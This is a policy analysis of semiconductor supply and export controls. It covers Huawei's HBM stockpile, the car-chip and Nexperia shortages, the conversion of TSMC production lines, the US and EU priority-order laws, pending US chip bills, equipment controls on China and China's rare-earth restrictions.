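The broker's price is weak evidence of how much old stock Huawei has left, because that stock was mostly HBM2E. The 950DT needs newer, faster memory, so Huawei could be short of HBM3E and still have HBM2E in storage. The 910C is a better test because it can use the stockpiled type, but its price also rose during a worldwide memory shortage, which could explain the increase. Huawei has probably used most of its stock, though the evidence can't rule out a reserve.

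Huawei could still make accelerators after using up its stockpile of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, about half of them 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that Chinese companies can supply. The control would then mainly reduce how many chips Huawei can make with fast memory, which matters most for generating text.

### Surprise or consultation

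Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, thinks the United States should have acted at once. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, he complained that the government had "telegraphed the bans on HBM for nine months". His own company's estimates make it possible to calculate what the last of those months was worth. If Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between 2 and 31 December, and Huawei received 80 per cent of them, it gained:

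7,000,000 × 0.8 ÷ 607,500 = 9.2 months of cover

A 29-day compliance period may therefore have delayed the control's effect by about nine months. Even if Samsung shipped only half that many in December, the delay would be more than four months.

US officials had reasons to consult other governments first. South Korea's cooperation makes it easier to identify who breaks the memory controls. The officials were also negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment. Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024) reports that they hoped the threat of applying American law to foreign products would persuade both governments to impose their own controls, but neither showed much interest. Because BIS put the memory and equipment controls in the same rule, Chinese companies may have gained extra time to buy HBM while officials negotiated mainly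 over equipment.

Companies can also point out problems that officials have missed. BIS wrote the foundry rule partly because companies had asked for clearer instructions on how to check an order. The tightened version of November 2026 took effect three days after its release. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes a source who said it affected smartphone and car chips as well as those for data centres. Some of that disruption might have been avoided if BIS had asked chip designers first.

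BIS can put some parts of a rule into effect before others. After the Sophgo discovery, it stopped TSMC's shipments with a letter and introduced detailed requirements for all foundries 81 days later. It could have handled memory similarly, by making the ban on shipments binding on 2 December and leaving the more complicated provisions until later. Three companies dominate the market for advanced HBM, so BIS would have had few suppliers to explain the ban to.

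Imposing a control without warning achieves less once buyers expect controls. Chinese companies began stockpiling HBM in early 2024, long before BIS announced the ban. If the ban had applied from 2 December and Samsung had shipped none of the 7 million stacks, Chinese companies would still have had 6 million, and Huawei's share would have lasted about eight months.

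## Giving some buyers priority and converting production lines

Besides using export controls to keep chips from some buyers, governments have tried to get existing factories to serve buyers they favour. How quickly a factory can do this depends on how much of its work has to change. In 2021 TSMC raised its output of car chips within months, using machines it already had. Adding memory capacity for AI chips, or converting a production line to a newer process, takes about a year. No American or European law lets a government order a factory in Taiwan to change its customers.

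### The car-chip shortage of 2021

According to Clarke's *Germany asks TSMC to prioritize automotive chips*, carmakers suspended their chip supplies when they closed their plants in the second quarter of 2020. Other industries then took up the capacity, so there were too few chips when the carmakers wanted them again. Volkswagen began cutting production of four models in December, by an estimated 100,000 vehicles, and Ford idled a German plant for a month, according to Argus Media.

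In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, asking her to stress to TSMC how much German carmakers needed more chips. The German government had already contacted TSMC directly, according to Autovista24's *Germany looks to Taiwan for semiconductor solution*. Wang spoke to TSMC's executives on 24 January. According to Kao and Lee (2021), TSMC replied that its production lines were full, but that it would give car chips priority if it could add capacity.

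On 21 May, 117 days after that conversation, TSMC announced that it would make 60 per cent more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020. These are small processors that control parts of a car such as the brakes and windows. Reuters (2021) quoted TSMC as saying it had done this with "a fixed short-term capacity". The capacity came from customers in other industries, according to the company's statement in the Taipei Times (2021). TSMC issued that statement a day after the US Commerce Department met chipmakers and their customers.

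The 60 per cent figure makes the change look larger than it was, because 2020 was a poor year. TSMC also said that output would be 30 per cent above 2019. If output in 2019 was 100, it was 130 in 2021, and in 2020 it was:

130 ÷ 1.6 = 81

About two-fifths of the increase therefore only restored what TSMC had stopped making in 2020. Most of the increase also came late in the year. TSMC reported in July that its microcontroller output in the first half had been 30 per cent higher than a year earlier.

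Car plants had to wait longer still. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told *60 Minutes* in May 2021 that car chips take seven to eight months to pass through the supply chain, because several suppliers handle them before the carmaker does. On that estimate, chips that TSMC started in late January reached car plants in late August or September. By then Covid outbreaks had closed suppliers in Southeast Asia, and extra wafers from Taiwan could not replace the missing parts. Toyota cut its planned production for September by 40 per cent.

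TSMC could afford to help because car chips brought in only about 3 per cent of its revenue in 2020. Even a 60 per cent increase in all of them would have used capacity worth less than 2 per cent of its sales. AI chips already take up too much of TSMC's capacity for a government to repeat this. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that they will use about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. If TSMC gave them all the rest, their output would rise by at most:

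- 40 ÷ 60 = 67 per cent in 2026
- 14 ÷ 86 = 16 per cent in 2027

It would also have no 3-nanometre wafers left for Apple and Qualcomm, which together provided about a third of its revenue in 2025.

### How an export stop reached car plants in 24 days

Carmakers ran short of chips again in October 2025 because of a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. Nexperia makes cheap, simple parts that cars cannot do without, such as diodes and transistors. On 30 September the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take power over the company's major decisions. On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from exporting certain products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its output to China for packaging, so the ban cut off finished parts that carmakers were expecting.

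Within about a week, Nexperia warned customers that it could no longer guarantee deliveries. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the ban. Beijing began letting some exports through in early November, after talks between the American and Chinese presidents, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

The ban affected supply faster than TSMC's extra production had because it applied to finished goods. Only the stock that carmakers and their suppliers held delayed its effect, and for cheap parts this was often a few weeks' worth. The ban was also quick to reverse because the finished parts were still in China.

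Nexperia's Dutch managers could put pressure on the Chinese packaging plant by withholding wafers, but this was a slower measure. They stopped shipments on 26 October, and the Chinese subsidiary said it had enough stock to supply customers beyond the end of the year. The Dutch government had authority over the headquarters but not over the plant in China, so it could not make the plant deliver.

### From ordinary memory to HBM

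Memory makers favoured AI companies in 2025 and 2026 because those companies paid more, not because any government told them to. Manufacturers make ordinary computer memory (DRAM) and the memory chips inside HBM on similar production lines, so they can choose which to produce when they start a wafer.

Making HBM also requires machines that connect the chips vertically and bond them into a stack, and these machines can be harder to get than wafers. IFP notes that Hanmi has a near-monopoly on the bonding machines SK Hynix uses, and that the supply of these machines limits SK Hynix's output at least as much as the supply of memory wafers does.

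Samsung aimed to increase its HBM capacity by almost 50 per cent by the end of 2026, to about 250,000 wafers a month. Samsung has about a fifth of the HBM market, so this would raise the world's capacity by about 10 per cent. SK Hynix and Micron, which have most of the rest, were building new factories that would not reach mass production before 2027.

When a manufacturer switches production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, other buyers lose more memory than AI companies gain. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. If Samsung took all 83,000 wafers from ordinary DRAM, the resulting HBM would hold about as much memory as 28,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM.

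The change also affects those buyers first. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM takes six to eight weeks longer to make than DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM. When a manufacturer switches wafers to HBM, DDR5 deliveries therefore fall more than a month before HBM deliveries rise.

By December 2025 Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. That month it announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, and stop shipping Crucial products by the end of February 2026. Nvidia reportedly cancelled plans to release a new gaming processor in 2026, which would be its first year without one in almost three decades. It was also expected to make 30 to 40 per cent fewer of some existing models. American PC makers looked to the Chinese company CXMT for ordinary memory.

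Price thus led manufacturers to shift more capacity than the appeals of 2021 did, but not much faster. A government that wanted more HBM for its own companies would have to wait just as long for bonding machines and finished stacks.

### Converting one TSMC process to another

TSMC's advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, according to a company figure reported by IFP. How the remaining tools affect the conversion of a production line depends on how closely related the two processes are.

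TSMC can switch production between chips made on its 5-nanometre family of processes with little new equipment. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips use different versions of the process, but the main machines are the same, and TSMC mostly changes settings such as temperature and pressure. It can start Blackwell wafers in place of H200 wafers as soon as it has the masks and materials, and finish them one production cycle later.

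Converting a line from 5 to 3 nanometres requires new machines. If the two processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their machines, a line with 1,000 machines needs 100 to 150 different ones. Every wafer has to go through every step, so the line cannot finish any 3-nanometre chips until all the missing types of machine are working. TSMC then has to run test wafers, adjust the process until enough chips work, and let customers check chips from the new line. A customer whose chip was designed for 5 nanometres also has to redesign it, because the two processes have different rules for laying out a circuit.

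*Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) describes one such project at Fab 15B, a factory in central Taiwan that mainly made older chips. TSMC reportedly planned to install 3-nanometre equipment in part of the building and produce 25,000 wafers a month there within a year. That would add an eighth to the 200,000 a month expected at its main 3-nanometre site by the end of 2026. The account comes from an interview with an industry expert, not from TSMC, so the dates are less certain than those in an official schedule.

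The factory already has clean rooms and trained staff. For comparison, TSMC planned to begin installing equipment in an additional section of its main 3-nanometre site in early 2027, start mass production around the middle of that year and reach 25,000 wafers a month a year later. That is 15 to 18 months from the first machines to full output, not counting construction. Conversion therefore saves at least three to six months, plus construction time.

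For some steps, TSMC can shift work between factories, which is quicker than a full conversion. Its 5- and 3-nanometre processes share equipment for the later stages of wafer production, and Global Semi Research reports that Fab 15B has taken over some orders from other factories for this reason.

Conversion can also hurt existing customers. Fab 15B had long run at about 70 per cent of capacity, but by the end of 2025 it was full. If TSMC removes working machines to make room, it has to turn away orders for older chips, possibly including some for cars.

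Even a successful conversion might not produce many more accelerators. Suppose each one needs two dies of about 800 square millimetres, as Nvidia's newest designs do, and 60 such dies fit on a wafer. If 70 per cent of them work, 25,000 wafers a month are enough for:

25,000 × 60 × 0.7 ÷ 2 = 525,000 accelerators

They would need 4.2 million HBM stacks a month, at eight stacks each. TSMC used about 3.3 million a month for all its customers in 2025, on the most natural reading of Jun He's figure. Unless memory makers more than doubled that amount, many of the new dies would have to go into other products or wait in storage.

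### What governments can order

In 2021 ministers could only ask for priority. Two existing laws go further, and two American bills would too, but only the existing laws let a government tell a manufacturer which order to fill first.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Does it reach a factory in Taiwan? | How soon it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | Companies in the United States that receive a "rated" order | No | They must accept or reject the order within 10 or 15 working days | Law since 1950; the power lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it |
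| EU Chips Act | Certain chipmakers in the EU, mainly subsidised ones | No | Only after EU governments declare a crisis | Law since September 2023; not used in the Nexperia dispute |
| GAIN AI Act | Companies that want to export advanced chips to China and other listed countries | Only if its chips go to those countries | House draft: detailed rules within 120 days | Dropped from the defence law in December 2025 |
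| AI OVERWATCH Act | BIS, and companies that supply advanced chips to China and other listed countries | Only if its chips go to those countries | On the day it becomes law | Agreed for the annual defence bill; not yet law |

#### Rated orders in the United States

Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require a company to fill an order that serves national defence before its other orders. BIS runs this system of "rated orders" for most industrial goods. A company must answer an ordinary rated order within 15 working days and one with the highest rating within 10. It has to accept unless one of a few exceptions applies, and it passes the rating on to its own American suppliers. The act also protects the company from claims by customers whose deliveries it delays as a result.

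The act doesn't cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but Nvidia is an American company and decides who gets most of the accelerators made there. The government could therefore use a rated order to send these accelerators to a different customer without changing production. If Nvidia took the full 15 working days to accept the order and then supplied finished servers, the new customer could have them running about eight weeks after placing it.

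The main legal difficulty would be showing that the purpose is "national defence". The term covers energy, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure as well as weapons, but a cloud company that wanted more chips only for its commercial customers would not automatically qualify. The act's last long renewal expired in September 2025, so the government can use this power only while Congress keeps extending it.

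#### Priority orders in the European Union

The EU Chips Act of 2023 was partly a response to the car-chip shortage. If a severe shortage threatens critical sectors such as health care, energy or defence, the European Commission can propose that the EU's governments declare a crisis. Once they do, the Commission can require certain chipmakers to put orders for those sectors first. This power covers factories with a special status under the act and companies that accepted the possibility in return for public money.

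These conditions make the tool slow to start and narrow in scope. The EU did not declare a crisis over Nexperia, and a priority order would have helped little because the missing parts were in China. Such an order would do even less for accelerators, since TSMC makes the leading ones in Taiwan and the factory it is building in Dresden will use older processes for car and industrial chips.

#### The GAIN AI Act

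The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first choice of advanced chips before a company could export them to a "country of concern". Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen such countries, including China. According to Mondaq, an exporter would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers, had no backlog of American requests and did not expect the sale to create one.

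Under the Senate bill described in ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*, the exporter would have had to advertise the chips publicly for at least 15 business days and prefer American buyers who could complete the purchase within 15 days. If the two periods ran consecutively, each sale would have taken about five weeks longer. A draft from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) required BIS to reject any application without a certificate and to write detailed rules within 120 days.

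For a chip in short supply, the backlog condition would probably have worked as a ban. Its effect on the H200 is less clear, because few American companies were still buying that chip while they waited for newer Nvidia chips. The effect would have depended on whether BIS counted only requests for the same chip.

Supporters hoped that Nvidia would use the freed capacity for American customers. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* gives the example of making more Blackwells instead of H20s. But the bill did not require this. A company that gave up exporting to China could have sold the same chips to Europe or the Gulf without offering them to American buyers first.

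The Senate passed the bill in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final law. Eastland reported that a year later Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, reminded Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing it, after Huang told a Senate hearing that the best chips should go to American companies.

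#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks's next bill mainly aims to stop sales to China, but it also protects American supply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Senate added its own version to the next defence bill in July, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied to remove it, according to a report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to keep it. The final text was not yet public, but Eastland's sources said it had changed little.

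Both versions would make BIS certify to Congress, at least 30 days before it approved a licence, that the sale would not harm the supply of chips to Americans. The House bill as introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), required enough memory and other components to meet "the entirety of the demand" from American buyers. BIS could hardly have certified that in 2026, when Micron could meet at most two-thirds of its orders. The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), required only that the licence not "adversely impact" availability, which leaves BIS more discretion.

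The Senate bill would act faster than any other measure. On the day it became law, it would cancel existing licences for advanced chips to China. BIS would then have to refuse each new application within one business day until two weeks after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a national AI strategy. The bill set no deadline for the strategy. BIS would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice, so it could not issue a licence until at least 44 days after Congress was sent the strategy.

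This would affect the H200s in Hong Kong, which the bill treats as part of China. If Nvidia still owned any of them, it would need a new licence to deliver them to a Chinese customer, even if Beijing agreed to let them in.

The bill would also make it harder for Nvidia to repeat its redesigns of 2022 and 2023. It would ban sales to China of chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as the B200, and of any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia could still design a chip as weak as the H20, but would need a licence to sell it there because of the chip's memory bandwidth. Eastland reports that the final version would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, whereas the Senate bill set no end date.

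The bill would give BIS 90 days to create a category of "trusted" American companies that could install their own chips in most other countries without a licence if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. The November 2026 rule already gives American companies a similar exemption in Malaysia and four other countries. The bill would not require TSMC or Nvidia to serve American companies first.

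## Controls on chipmaking equipment and China's own output

Controls on chipmaking equipment take years to reduce output, because factories keep using the machines they already have, whereas an export ban on chips can stop a delivery within days. The United States first restricted equipment for China's advanced chipmakers in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed nine to eleven months later, and Chinese companies bought large amounts of equipment in the meantime. In 2026 Huawei will probably make accelerators with the combined arithmetic performance of about 880,000 H200s. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits that output more than a lack of customers does.

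### How a missing machine reduces output

Suppose a chipmaker processes 50,000 wafers a month and plans to open a new line of 10,000 every year, starting a year from now. If a foreign government bans sales of new machines today, the company still processes 50,000 wafers next month. It loses only the planned growth, starting with 10,000 wafers a month when the first new line was due. If it has machines for two lines in storage, it can open those on schedule and loses nothing until the third is due, three years from now.

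A chipmaker also needs its machines long before a line reaches full output (15 to 18 months before, in TSMC's plan for its main 3-nanometre site). A line due to open soon after a ban may therefore already have most of its equipment. A shortfall in wafers reduces accelerator deliveries about five months later.

The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If that is right, a ban on new lithography machines in early 2027 would not reduce their output until about 2030. A shortage of another kind of machine could reduce it sooner, since each wafer has to pass through every manufacturing step.

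### New machines, spare parts and servicing

ASML has never shipped China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine light through a thin layer of water. SMIC, China's largest foundry, can make 7-nanometre chips with these machines by printing a layer in several passes. This takes more machine time per wafer, so SMIC loses more output when a machine breaks down than it would with a single pass.

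A government can withhold new machines, the parts that existing machines use up, or the engineers who maintain them.

| What is withheld | When output would fall | What could delay the fall |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | When the next line is due and the stock has run out; up to three years for CXMT and YMTC | Stored machines; Chinese machines |
| Spare parts | When the factory's stock of a short-lived part runs out; no published estimate | Stored parts; unauthorised suppliers |
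| Servicing | Within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+ | Engineers already in China |

Restricting spare parts could have the quickest effect because some parts wear out in normal use, whereas a ban on new machines would leave a factory with all the machines it already has. The excimer laser that produces a DUV machine's light, for example, has to be replaced when it is exhausted. If a lack of parts put 5 per cent of a factory's remaining lithography machines out of action every month, the factory would have 54 per cent of them working after a year.

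Estimates of how much Chinese factories depend on foreign servicing vary widely. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think the factories' advanced tools would be inoperable within a year without foreign engineers, but expresses doubt about this. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and these engineers could work directly for the factories if the companies left. Parts would be harder to replace. Beijing RSLaser could supply some light sources, but nobody knows how well Chinese factories would manage.

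The October 2022 rule restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and ChinaTalk confirms that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in the factories concerned. Four years later, those factories are still running and have expanded, so the claim that everything would stop within a year is probably wrong for etching, deposition and inspection machines. It could still be right for lithography, because ASML has continued to service its machines and China has no equivalent proven in volume production.

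### The months between the American, Japanese and Dutch rules

The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the machines an advanced factory needs, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make others, so the United States could not cut off China's supply alone. It imposed its own controls first and then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands. News of an agreement came out in late January 2023, and the Japanese and Dutch governments announced their plans in March.

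| In force | Government | Main change | Days after first US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | First controls on equipment for advanced chips in China | 0 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment | 289 |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for newer DUV immersion machines | 329 |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | More equipment and more destinations | 406 |
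| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for two older DUV immersion models | 701 |
| 31 December 2024 | United States | Compliance date for most of the new equipment controls | 816 |

The full effect of the Dutch rule was delayed further because ASML held licences to ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. Chinese buyers thus had about 11 months between the first news of the agreement and the last of these deliveries. In December 2023 China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

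China's total imports of chipmaking machines reached almost $40 billion in 2023, according to Chinese customs data. The industry association SEMI, which counts sales by Chinese toolmakers as well, put equipment sales in China at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. If sales had stayed at the 2022 level, China would have bought $56.6 billion of equipment in the next two years instead of $86.2 billion. The difference is:

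(86.2 − 56.6) ÷ 28.3 = 1.05 years of purchases

Not all of this was stockpiling for advanced chips, since Chinese companies were also building many factories for older chips and the totals include foreign-owned plants. ASML said that many of its 2023 deliveries to China were for backlogged orders from 2022 or earlier. But the machines that arrived in the gap included the NXT:2000i class of DUV machine, which the Dutch rule restricted. SMIC uses this class in its 7-nanometre lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

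In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended American export controls to more foreign-made equipment, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands. It also confirmed that a software key that renews the right to use a machine falls under the same controls as the machine. BIS has not substantially changed the equipment controls since then, according to ChinaTalk.

ASML's sales to China have fallen as Chinese companies have used up or finished building their stocks. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. IO+ gives 33 per cent for 2025, probably because its figure excludes servicing.

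### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China

The equipment rules also affected foreign companies' factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes ordinary memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing. None of these factories makes accelerators, but the Wuxi plant has produced about 40 per cent of SK Hynix's ordinary memory, so a sudden halt in production there would have worsened the worldwide shortage.

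BIS gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year exemptions in October 2022. It then replaced these with standing permission to import American equipment, for Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2023 and for TSMC in 2024. At the end of August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the Korean companies' permissions, and TSMC learned at about the same time that it would lose its own. All three permissions ended on 31 December, 120 days after BIS published the change for the Korean companies' plants.

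The companies did not have to stop production. Around the new year the US government granted each of them a licence for 2026. It had said it would approve equipment to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

A plant on these terms loses little output in the first year. Over several years it falls behind factories elsewhere, which can install newer machines and make more memory from each wafer. Annual licences also let the US government tighten the terms without writing another rule, because the companies need a new approval for 2027.

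### SMIC's advanced wafers

Estimates of China's capacity for advanced chips in 2026 differ by a factor of three or more. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a figure of less than 20,000 wafers a month for the whole country in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. One figure may measure installed capacity and the other actual output, or the two sources may define "advanced" differently.

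Yield is even less certain. *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), from the Russian telecoms news site MForum.ru, mentions a rumour that the yield of SMIC's 7-nanometre process is only 30 per cent. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of almost 40 per cent for Huawei's accelerators. Larger dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect.

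Even the lower figures leave enough wafers for Huawei. Of the 1.5 million Ascend accelerators that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, 1.07 million belong to the new 950 series, which uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. About 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If 30 per cent of the dies and 80 per cent of the finished packages work, Huawei needs:

1,070,000 × 2 ÷ 0.8 ÷ (140 × 0.3) = 63,700 wafers a year

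That is about 5,300 a month. The other 430,000 accelerators are 910Cs, which use larger dies. At the same density of defects, only about 13.5 per cent of those dies would work, so SMIC would need another 8,300 wafers a month to make them all. It probably needs fewer, because Huawei also had dies from TSMC.

The total is at most 13,600 wafers a month. If SMIC can make 60,000, it has plenty left over. If China's whole capacity is 20,000, about 6,400 remain for phone processors and every other Chinese chip designer. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes such a shortage, and TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for SMIC's wafers could prevent Cambricon, Huawei's main domestic rival, from tripling its output. Wafer supply may therefore limit the smaller designers, even though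 memory limits Huawei.

SMIC's published results don't settle the question because they combine old and new processes. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, the company used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and could not meet all its orders, but most of its growth came from power-management and other supporting chips, not accelerators.

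SMIC also added capacity for 50,000 large wafers a month across all its processes in 2025 and planned to add about 40,000 more in 2026, according to MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026). The controls have therefore not stopped it from equipping new lines, though many of these can make only older chips.

### CXMT's high-bandwidth memory

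CXMT is China's largest maker of ordinary memory and its best hope of replacing foreign HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. For comparison, Samsung alone aimed for about 250,000 a month by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI assumes it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator, so only wafers started by the end of July can contribute to that year's output. If CXMT increased its HBM production steadily during 2026, it would start about 210,000 wafers over the year, but only 86,000 of them (41 per cent) by the end of July.

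Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 accelerators in 2026. Even this may be too high, since volume production had reportedly not begun by late November. Their memory is also about two generations behind the best from South Korea.

Equipment controls slow CXMT less than they might because they cover only some of the machines used to stack chips. Epoch AI lists the machines that deposit metal in the vertical connections as controlled, but most of those that cut, align and bond the chips as uncontrolled. Lam Research's machines for etching the connections are controlled, but Tokyo Electron's are not. Chinese companies have been buying equipment while they can. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

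### Huawei's output in H200 equivalents

The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, so estimates in H100 equivalents also apply to the H200. Epoch AI divides each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.505

The 910C does not directly support the same 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares its speed on 16-bit numbers. The 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 0.789 of an H200.

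| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 | H200s per chip | H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Mostly stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.789 | 339,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | About 880,000 |

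This is less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing power, so the national total would be about 1.1 million H200 equivalents. Only the first two kinds of accelerator in the table could be made entirely with Chinese memory. Together they have the computing power of 500,000 H200s, which is a better guide to what Huawei could make without foreign memory.

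Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis's projection of 805,000 was at least twice as high as either. An estimate of the chips SMIC can make will be lower than one that includes accelerators with dies from TSMC. If each accelerator contains two dies, a count of dies will be twice the count of accelerators.

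Analysts also have to guess which models Huawei will make. McGuire assumes it will make one million accelerators in 2026 in his central case and two million in his high case, with half of them 910Cs and half 950s in both cases. By Epoch AI's conversion, these totals are equivalent to about 650,000 and 1.3 million H200s.

All these figures use the chips' theoretical speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C achieved about 60 per cent of the H100's performance in practice, rather than the theoretical 79 per cent. Correcting for this in the 910C alone lowers Huawei's total from 880,000 to about 800,000. If CXMT supplied no usable HBM in 2026, the total would fall by another 120,000.

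### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close the gap between American controls and those of US allies. It would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to any buyer in China, according to Tom's Hardware. It would also name five Chinese companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. BIS would have to review license applications for equipment, spare parts and servicing for all their factories with a presumption of denial, including factories of any subsidiary they set up later.

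The US government would have 150 days to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules. Zhang reports that the Senate version would let it extend this period by up to 90 days. If the talks failed, the government would apply American law to the allies' machines, which contain American technology.

The Dutch government opposes the bill and says it alone should decide on Dutch exports. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be nearly €5 billion. He also expects further restrictions to speed up China's development of competing machines.

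The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and its sponsors expected Congress to include it in the annual defence bill. Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending on 4 December 2026. If the president signed it on 31 December, the allies' deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. If servicing then stopped and yields began to drop 12 to 18 months later, SMIC's output would start to fall between mid-2028 and early 2029.

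The act would also be slow to reverse. BIS can lift its own controls with a rule that takes effect on publication, but only Congress could remove restrictions it had written into law.

### China's rare-earth controls

China can restrict the equipment industry too. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and coatings. Since April 2025 exporters have needed licences for seven of them, including yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines. This requirement is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

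In October 2025 Beijing announced a much broader rule. It added five metals and, for the first time, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips. Officials would have reviewed each export for use in advanced logic or memory chips or the machines that make them. The main provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December, 53 days after the announcement, but Beijing suspended them in November as part of its trade truce with Washington.

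The suspension was due to last a year. On 9 November 2026 China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on the same day. China's separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States remains suspended until 27 January, although exporters still need licences, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

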